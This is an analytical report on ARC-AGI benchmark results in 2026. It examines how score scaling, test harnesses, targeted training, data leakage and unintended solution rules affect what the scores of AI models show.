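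In a common model of test-taking, the chance of solving a task depends on the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. If ability rises steadily, scores rise slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. One reason to prefer the logit scale for a test made of separate tasks is that it turns this S-shaped curve into a straight line if all the tasks are equally difficult, though only roughly if their difficulty varies.

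Here are four scores from the Standard harness. The gains use unrounded values.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Logit | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | −5.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.4 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The gains rank in the opposite order when measured in logits instead of points. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 is the smallest in points but by far the largest in logits, because the odds rose almost twentyfold, compared with about fourfold from Opus 5 to Astra. On the logit scale, the largest gain had already occurred by 9 July, when leading models still scored below 10%.

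This calculation is only an illustration, mainly because RHAE is not a share of successes. Very different systems can score about 30%. One might play 30% of the games perfectly and complete no levels in the rest. Another might finish only the first three levels of every six-level game, and a third might complete everything but need 1.8 times as many moves as the baseline. All three have the same logit, but nothing in the formula justifies the conclusion that they are equally able.

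The result also depends on which scores one includes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% (a logit of −4.2) around the start of June. Adding this score splits the largest gain in two. The four gains are then 1.3, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4, which looks like fairly even progress from one leading model to the next.

The test conditions also changed. Shortly before publishing the Opus 4.8 score, the foundation reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from move to move. GPT-5.5 had played under the old wording, so the new prompt may have contributed to the largest gain. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 on these games at only one reasoning setting, below the maximum. A higher Opus 5 score would make the last gain smaller.

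The logit transform magnifies differences near the bottom of the scale, including those caused by noise. A few lucky openings could have reversed the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, yet the gap between them is 0.9 logits, more than half the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5.

### A prediction that failed

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need more moves than people. It thought that even a system that could finish a game might have to explore far more than a person would, which was one reason it scored efficiency.

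GPT-6 Astra disproved the prediction after just over five months by beating the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model generally plays within the human range once it "understands" a game's mechanics. The original expectation still holds for brute-force methods, which try large numbers of moves.

This pattern helps explain why scores rose so steeply between July and September. Models learned to finish games and to play them efficiently at more or less the same time, so each game that a model figured out added nearly its full value to the score. If efficiency had come later, the squared penalty for extra moves would have held scores down for a while.

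Astra's advantage is narrower than the 96% suggests, however. Astra could reason at length before every key press without lowering its score, whereas human players had a time limit and might reasonably try something just to see what happened. Move counts also leave out what a system learned before the game began. Chollet's definition counts that learning as experience, and nobody has measured it for Astra. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of each new game than the median finisher.

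### The 2026 competition and plans for ARC-AGI-4

Commercial models reached these scores on their makers' own servers, but competition entrants have much less to work with. The rules in ARC Prize (2026) bar internet access during scoring, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude. Entrants must also publish their code to win a prize.

The foundation announced the results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Four teams passed 85%, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) notes that Chen's was the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize awarded. Entries had closed on 2 November, so open, offline systems passed 85% within about 19 months of ARC-AGI-2's launch, about six months after the commercial models did.

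Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score with the Standard harness, although the games and the software were different. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder took Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, removed parts of it and stored most of the rest at low precision so that it would fit on the permitted hardware, which for ARC-AGI-2 was four graphics processors for twelve hours. For the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently wrote and tested programs that might express the rule, and another step inspected and revised their answers. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, each agent tried its ideas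 in short runs of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

A year earlier, ARC Prize had judged that high accuracy on the grid puzzles required only engineering, while solving them cheaply would take new scientific ideas. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component, which suggests that engineering also did much to lower the cost. The open models that entrants could build on had also improved. More teams competed too. Faisal counts 8,466 across the two contests, compared with 1,455 in 2025.

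The foundation will not run another official Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-2. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to produce new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Scoring will probably be harder than before, because a grid puzzle has a correct answer and a game has a winning position, while an invention has neither. If the designers again choose tasks that people can do and current models can't, the first scores will be low however fast AI is improving.

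## How the software around a model changes its score

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. A rise in score that comes from the harness alone is called a scaffolding gain. The first harness may have kept the model from using an ability it already had, or the second may have done part of the task for it. To tell which, one has to examine what each harness does between moves.

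### What the original harness discarded

ARC Prize announced at launch that official ARC-AGI-3 scores would use no harness. But some software still has to show the model the board and carry out its moves, and that software also determines what the model can remember. The instructions printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, only a few sentences long, told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. Models got no tools. According to OpenAI, they also weren't told how the test scored them, so they had no instruction to limit their moves.

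Each turn had four steps:

1. The harness sent the model the record of the game so far and the current board, written out as text.
2. The model reasoned in private, then wrote a reply that named a move.
3. The harness made the move, kept the reply and deleted the private reasoning.
4. If the record had grown beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

Formatting errors probably lowered the models' scores very little. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* says that the harness accepts plain text containing the name of a move and prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid.

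Losing the reasoning mattered more. A model was given its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and insights behind them, so before every move it had to work out the game again from that record.

Dropping old messages made this worse. A board has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold at most about 42 boards, and fewer when a move sets off an animation. People need about 50 moves for level 6 of the game vc33. By the end of that level, a model that needed the same number of moves could no longer have seen the level's start or the easy opening level that teaches the controls. It would have lost what it learned from them unless it had kept copying it into newer replies.

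ARC Prize published its May study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 before anyone had pointed out that the test software discarded a model's plans after each move. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the findings as faults in the models, and some of them may have been. But GPT-5.5 often found the right idea and then failed to act on it, as one would also expect if it lost its plans after each move.

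### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July and at first also thought the model "didn't appear too bright". It then rebuilt the harness on its own API, the interface outside software uses to call a model, and turned on two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

The first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can read its earlier thoughts at the next move. The other, compaction, replaces the cutoff. When the conversation gets too long, the system summarizes it and continues from the summary. OpenAI kept the limit at nearly the same length, 175,000 tokens instead of characters. (Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text, and here each cell of the board takes about one.)

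The two settings together raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as many output tokens. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI observed that Sol followed more coherent strategies, and that it thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

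Sol's official score of 7.8% doesn't belong in this comparison because it comes from the semi-private games. Comparing it with 38.3% would make a threefold gain look fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, since it compares Sol's 38.3% on public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on semi-private ones. ARC Prize lists no newer semi-private score for Sol, so it is unknown whether Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the same games.

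OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model and ended its post by recommending its API to developers. ARC Prize provided better evidence in September, when it ran a similar comparison on hidden games.

### ARC Prize's own comparison

ARC Prize now uses two setups. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every provider, and a model can carry forward whatever notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features for managing a long conversation, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

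| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

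The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were measured at different effort levels, the first at maximum and the second at high. At maximum effort in both setups, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted, but ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%. Press reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% were comparing different harnesses as well as different models.

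With the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points above its best Standard score. That setting should leave hardly any private reasoning to retain, so most of the gain presumably comes from how the adapter preserves the game's history.

In the Standard column, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it thinks in private and loses the result. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

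Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both setups, they used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. More computing therefore cannot explain the higher scores.

By November, models from three companies showed the same pattern. Faisal reports the Standard scores, and the adapter scores match the best results on ARC Prize's list. The list doesn't include the harness, so the second figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score.

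| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first and how far apart the models seem to be. Their scores span 31 points in one column and less than 3 in the other. Gemini 4 Argon gained the most partly because it had the most room to improve. But Fable 5.2's lead with the Standard harness suggests there is also a real difference between the models, perhaps because Fable 5.2 is better at writing down what it will need later.

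### Which settings are fair

ARC Prize considers writing good notes part of the test. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the model decides what to keep. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. The shared interface also makes it easier to compare companies, and outsiders can read the notes. With the Provider Adapter, the retained reasoning is hidden from ARC Prize.

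OpenAI argues that a test should match how people train and use a model. Its models learn to reason in private, and that reasoning is kept for later, so they have had little need to learn to copy their conclusions into a reply. A low Standard score may therefore reflect the lack of a habit that neither training nor customers require.

The comparison with human test-takers also supports OpenAI on this point. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure, and the people in the testing center could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. However, they had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so the same reasoning counts against a harness that provides those.

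In his answer to OpenAI's July post, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but accepted this as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder read the answer as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It also reported that it was unresolved whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

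The ban on custom harnesses follows from Chollet's condition that a task should be new to the developers as well as to the system. ARC Prize had also tested the risk by hiring researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then trying the harnesses on all 25. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but on bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness. The designers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

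This trial showed that Opus could read the boards and win at least one game through the existing interface, but it did not test what happens when a model can keep its own reasoning. ARC Prize therefore went too far when it also concluded from the trial that the API format was not what held models back.

Chollet's rule is harder to apply when a technique moves from an outside harness into the model. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first applied to GPT-3 from outside and OpenAI later built into o1. Once a company has moved a technique behind its API, the technique counts as part of the model, and outsiders can no longer check whether the company developed it with these puzzles in mind.

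### Refinement loops on the grid puzzles

A similar question had come up a year earlier, on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition, describes the refinement loop as the year's defining theme. In this loop, the system proposes a program, tests it, and uses the result to write a better one. Grid puzzles suit this method because every task comes with worked examples. A program that turns each example input into the right output has probably captured the rule. If the output is wrong, the mismatch helps locate the error.

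Poetiq built the best-known loop. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's software has a language model write code for a task, runs the code, checks it and repairs the errors. It then combines several independent runs to make the answer more reliable.

Poetiq's verified 54% cost about $30 per task, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5's 37.6%. Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, so that comparison reflects the difference between the two models as well as the effect of the scaffolding. ARC Prize puts the cost of Gemini 3 Pro's own 31% at $0.81 per task, which means the scaffolding added 23 points at nearly 40 times the cost. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Opus 4.5 as the base model, at about $60 per task.

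The Provider Adapter made Astra's runs cheaper, whereas Poetiq's loop raised accuracy through repeated attempts. The loop also relied on people knowing that tasks of this kind can be solved by short programs with checkable outputs. ARC Prize called the refinement harnesses of that time domain-specific. Poetiq accepted that description for its puzzle solver but not for the larger system that produced it.

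The advantage of adding a harness didn't last long. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 without one. ARC Prize had predicted that companies would build general forms of refinement into their models, and reasoning models already do something like it when they check and revise an answer. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned for 96 tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Companies have not disclosed how much of the later improvement came from this internal refinement.

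### Agents that write code to play the games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without worked examples, but every move gives the player new evidence. Several harnesses use this evidence the way Poetiq used the example grids. The model writes a small program that predicts what each move will do, and the harness lets it test the program against the record of the game so far.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why code works better here than notes. An earlier version of the agent kept its memory in prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. A wrong rule could go unnoticed in these notes because there was no way to run them. A rule written as a script can be run on the recorded moves, and any mismatch shows that the rule needs revision.

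*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that uses very little software. The harness adds every board, move and outcome to a log file and never summarizes it. The model gets a prompt of about 30 lines and ordinary coding tools to search the log, which can grow beyond 320,000 lines. The work won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026.

Fox and colleagues also took their harness apart to see which pieces mattered. These are GPT-5.5's scores on the public games, with at most 500 moves per game:

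| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| All coding tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, with permission only to read files | 23.1% |
| The log, with text search added | 27.2% |
| The log, with Python added as well | 38.3% |
| The log and all coding tools | 41.2% |

The gain appeared when the model had both a full log and code to search it. The full log alone was no more useful than code without it. The model's own notes added little once it had the log. When the researchers wiped all its other files after every turn, the score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%.

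The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show enough of what the player needs to know. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the board shows most of what matters, the model did well with or without the log.

PRO-LONG is a hard case for Chollet's rule. Its developers designed it partly for ARC-AGI-3, but the method doesn't depend on colored grids. They also tested it on NetHack, an old dungeon game in which death is permanent, and let the log carry over from one attempt to the next. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. This improvement is much better evidence of generality than a high score on ARC-AGI-3 alone. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, it still treated the result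 as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Some of the highest harness scores also benefit from keeping the best result of repeated runs. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but taking its best run on each game gives 60.1%. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public games with Schema, their custom harness. They used a higher reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Selection matters less when a model rarely fails. With PRO-LONG and a limit of 2,000 moves, Claude Fable 5 scored 94.6% in single runs and 97.4% when counting the better of two.

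### Ability that was there and ability that the tools add

ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made, so all of the ability behind that score is human. The Provider Adapter contributes far less. It gives Astra no rules, hints or code tools, only better access to what the model has already seen and thought. Most of Astra's gain with the adapter is best explained as ability that it already had but could not use. But the adapter also supplies some memory management, because compaction determines what Astra remembers, a choice the Standard harness leaves to the model.

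PRO-LONG does both. In m0r0, GPT-5.5 had to work out the rules and express them as a program, and the harness gave no instructions for doing so. The computer then searched through the possible positions of the two blocks and found routes of more than 50 moves. A language model, like a person, would struggle to do that search reliably without running code.

An experiment on the adapter could separate these sources more cleanly by running the same model on the same games in four conditions: with neither setting, with retained reasoning only, with compaction only, and with both. A fifth condition would keep the Standard harness but add a one-sentence instruction to copy conclusions and plans into every reply. If that instruction recovered most of the gap, the model must already have been able to play the games and keep useful notes, but didn't keep them without being told to. If the gap remained,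 the model would be worse at managing its own memory.

For harnesses with code, the experiment would let the model run programs that check its rules against past moves but not programs that search for a solution. Any drop in the score would show how much the computer's search contributed. The researchers would need to give each condition the same budget and repeat the runs, because otherwise the effect of extra attempts could be mistaken for that of a better harness. They should also finalize the harness before anyone on the team sees the test games. A forecaster adjusting for scaffolding gains would want these results, ideally for several models.

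Comparing models in similar harnesses is informative. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games in July. With the Provider Adapter, which uses the same two features, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private games in September. The games differ, but Sol had scored lower on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games is unlikely to explain the 60-point gap. Most of it must come from changes in the model and its training.

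## How training for the format and shortcuts raise scores

Training probably explains most of GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but training can raise a puzzle score without making a model better at unfamiliar problems in general. Test tasks may leak into the training data. A developer may train a model on so many imitation tasks that the real ones are mostly familiar. Or the model may get the right answer from a rule the designers didn't intend, which could fail on the next puzzle. Imitation tasks and unintended rules can raise a score even if the test stays secret.

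### Leaked tasks and published tasks

Semi-private tasks could end up in companies' training data, though ARC Prize considers the risk small. ARC Prize could check by running a commercial model on the fully private games and comparing the scores, but that would expose those games too.

Anyone may train on published tasks. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1's public training set before the model scored 75.7% in December 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison quotes. OpenAI told the foundation that it had used 75% of the set. This broke no rule, since the set exists for training, and OpenAI staff said the set made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But the foundation couldn't tell how much this training had helped, because it had no version of o3 without it to test.

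The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium reasoning effort and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI said it had not trained this version on ARC tasks. The released model also used less computing and was a different model from the o3 that had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, so the two scores don't show how much of the drop came from the lack of ARC training.

### Training on imitation tasks

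ARC-AGI-1 has only a few hundred public tasks, but a developer can make many more. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then starts again.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles, so a secret task will often resemble something from training, which leaves the model less to work out on the spot. Chollet describes this as the developer "buying" skill with training data.

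The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main published evidence, in *ARC Prize 2025*, comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as digits, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colors. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and referred to magenta as 6, matching the colors ARC uses to display those digits. The foundation concluded that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC data, but could not tell whether Google had intended this or how much it had raised the score.

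A model's knowledge of ARC's color code is good evidence that it has seen ARC material, but weak evidence that it was trained on large numbers of imitation puzzles. The color code has presumably appeared in public programs and discussion about ARC for years, so a model could have learned it without practicing on any imitation puzzles.

A better test is to change the code and see whether the score drops. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation tasks:

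| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The puzzles were otherwise identical, but GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The drop could overstate the effect of training if symbols are harder for a model for some other reason. It could also understate the effect, because a model that has practiced on imitation puzzles may have learned common types of rule that would also help with symbols.

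Chollet has accused OpenAI of deliberately targeting ARC-AGI-2. He told Fast Company he believed the company had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for the test. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread by wjfox, funkervogt and colleagues (2026), quoted his remarks in March 2026. The amount is Chollet's estimate, not a figure from OpenAI, and he has a stake in the question because he designed the test and co-founded an AI company, Ndea.

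NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition, trained a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on synthetic puzzles, then trained it further on the examples in each test task. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winning entries used hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%. Training on these puzzles clearly helped, but at that scale it left the entries far from solving the test.

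### What very small models can solve

Very small models have little general ability, so their scores help show how much of it a format demands. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in 2025, has 7 million parameters and no training in language. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates an internal scratch pad several times and then uses it to revise a draft answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

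A small specialist model that can't read text scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times the 5% scored by GPT-4o, which could write working software. A moderate score on that test is therefore poor evidence of general ability. The specialist model scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that this version is harder to solve with a small specialist.

CompressARC, another prizewinner, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle's grids, and searches for the shortest description of them. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card. Practice on imitation tasks can't explain this result, because CompressARC trains on no other puzzles. By Chollet's definition, it is arguably an efficient learner, though a very narrow one.

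A third small model shows how directly data can buy skill. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new grid puzzles and checked them by hand. They trained VARC, a model with 18 million parameters, on three examples of each puzzle, and it then solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 examples of each puzzle it solved 77.4%. The best of the eight language models they tested got 63.5%, but from only three examples. VARC overtook them because it had eight times as much practice, which is why Chollet wants experience counted. (The Tiny Recursive Model managed 7.4% with three examples, although Mondorf and colleagues left out the extra data and repeated guesses that can help such models.)

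The games in ARC-AGI-3 seem to require more. Entrants in the 2026 competition used open models that fit on a single graphics processor and are small compared with commercial ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists the first milestone winner at 1.21% on the hidden games. That entry used a 27-billion-parameter model, nearly 4,000 times the size of the Tiny Recursive Model. Banwait's own entry, built on a newer model, scored 16.53% on hidden games and about 60% on public ones.

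Preparation that carried over poorly from the public games to new ones would produce a gap like this. Faisal mentions another entrant who found that the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. But Banwait calculated the public figure differently, and the nine-hour limit for the whole hidden set may also have lowered the hidden-set score. The contest's eventual winner reached 72.56%, so open models could score well on hidden games.

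### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. Beger and colleagues tested this with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for a written rule with each answer on 480 test grids. Team members judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong. They compared the models' rules with ones people had written in an earlier study.

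In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least common color codes, sort them and return the second smallest. The codes are arbitrary numbers, so their order has no meaning, but the rule fit the examples and produced the right answer.

These are the results for models that received the grids as text and could run code:

| | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Unclear or no rule |
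|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people when only the correctness of the grids counted. If answers also had to use the intended rule, o3 would score 55% and people between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear rules were sound. o3's lead would therefore disappear or nearly disappear.

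A model might not have used its stated rule to solve the puzzle, but the grid at least matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined. A more serious problem with the comparison is that people saw pictures while the models saw digits. People working from digits might also have noticed odd numerical patterns, but nobody has tested this.

An unintended rule matters most if it fails on new inputs. ARC-AGI tasks usually have only one or two test grids, so such a rule can still pass. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their puzzles ten test grids. The best language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. At least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles, so most of the puzzles were solvable.

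If the model had found either the full rule for each puzzle or no rule at all, these two percentages would be close together. It would have got all ten grids right in only about 1% of puzzles if it had solved each grid independently with the same 63.5% chance. The actual result lies between these two cases, which suggests that the model had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. Errors in copying large grids probably also explain some of the failures.

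Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of real abstraction in the model. Its internal activity tended to be similar on puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object. At the layer where this was clearest, the activity on a puzzle was closer to that on a puzzle with the same operation than to that on one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure barely fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They have not shown that the model uses this structure to find its answers.

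Nobody appears to have run such checks on the leading models of late 2026. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are probably harder to solve with unintended rules, because a player has to keep applying the same rules over at least six levels, and a wrong rule usually wastes moves.

### Failures to read the grid

Scores can also be too low, because a solver has to read the grid correctly before it can look for the rule.

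In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated describing the images from solving the puzzle. A model first described the images one at a time, so that it couldn't compare examples to look for the rule. It then tried to solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller grid puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to misread images.

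This is good evidence that reading was a problem, but GPT-4o still failed four out of five puzzles with the descriptions. The models were also old by 2026 standards, and official ARC-AGI tests have mostly given models text instead of images. Beger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model, o3, which stated the intended rule for 40% of the test grids when given images but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

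For ARC-AGI-3, Banwait argues that perception matters more than planning. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in different forms. Given the board as raw numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 moves. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 moves. With an image, a description of the layout, and code, it needed 6, while a person needs about 10. This was a single trial on one level of a public game. Banwait's full system supports the claim less strongly. It scored 59.4% on the public games in a run without its written description of the board and 63.5% in a run with it.

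The foundation designed the games to test reasoning rather than perception, and the best commercial results suggest that receiving the board as text no longer limits the strongest models much. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which changed what the model could remember but not how it received the board. Misreading the board may still explain part of the very low scores in March.

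### How much of the 2026 rise came from targeted training?

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to make targeted training harder. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games also use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. A developer who trained only on the public games would therefore gain little.

Companies could still train on thousands of generated games with the same screen, controls and level structure. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants its official leaderboard to discount it, but can't inspect companies' training data. Games suit the training loop because the software records when a player has won. In the March remarks, Chollet said he expected companies to target ARC-AGI-3 as they had ARC-AGI-2, at greater cost.

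General-purpose models improved on all three versions, which is one argument against this explanation. By November, GPT-6.2 models scored at least 95% on each, counting the Provider Adapter result for ARC-AGI-3. But every company had the same reason to train for every version, so the improvement doesn't rule out the explanation. The scores also didn't always rise together. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The harness lowered the ARC-AGI-3 score, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

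Another reply is that learning a format is itself a skill. The people in the testing center had a lifetime of experience with screens and buttons, and many had presumably played video games. If practice on generated games teaches a model to explore, form hypotheses and test them, that could be useful well beyond the benchmark. But if the model needs another large round of practice for the next unfamiliar format, the developers are still doing much of the adapting.

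The replays are at most weak evidence about whether the models practiced on similar games. In May, ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the new games for others they knew from training, which would be surprising if they had practiced on many close imitations. By September, GPT-6 Astra was keeping notes in a compact code, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize says Astra generated the code on the fly, but a model could also develop this habit by practicing on similar games.

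Better evidence could come from several sources:

- **Training records.** A company could disclose how many ARC-like games it used and how much computing it spent on them.
- **A comparison model.** It could train the same model without those games and have ARC Prize test both versions. The difference in score would be the most direct measure of what the practice contributed.
- **Disguised games.** ARC Prize could keep the rules of its hidden games but change the symbols, board shape and controls. It would need to test people on the new versions too, in case the changes made the games harder for everyone.
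- **Games in another format.** If a model's advantage carried over to unfamiliar games that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3, the training would have taught it something more general.

None of this appears to be public for the models behind the 2026 rise. ARC Prize's September post on Astra covers scores, costs and replays but not whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. The closest published experiment is the symbol test by Beger and colleagues, which used an older model and grid puzzles. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether targeted training accounts for a small or large share of the rise.

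## How laboratories and the test's makers use the scores in public claims

A company that announces a score chooses which result to show, what to compare it with and what to call it. Reporters then shorten the announcement, often cutting the test conditions first. This has happened with ARC-AGI scores at several launches, starting with OpenAI's o3.

### From a prize target to an "AGI threshold"

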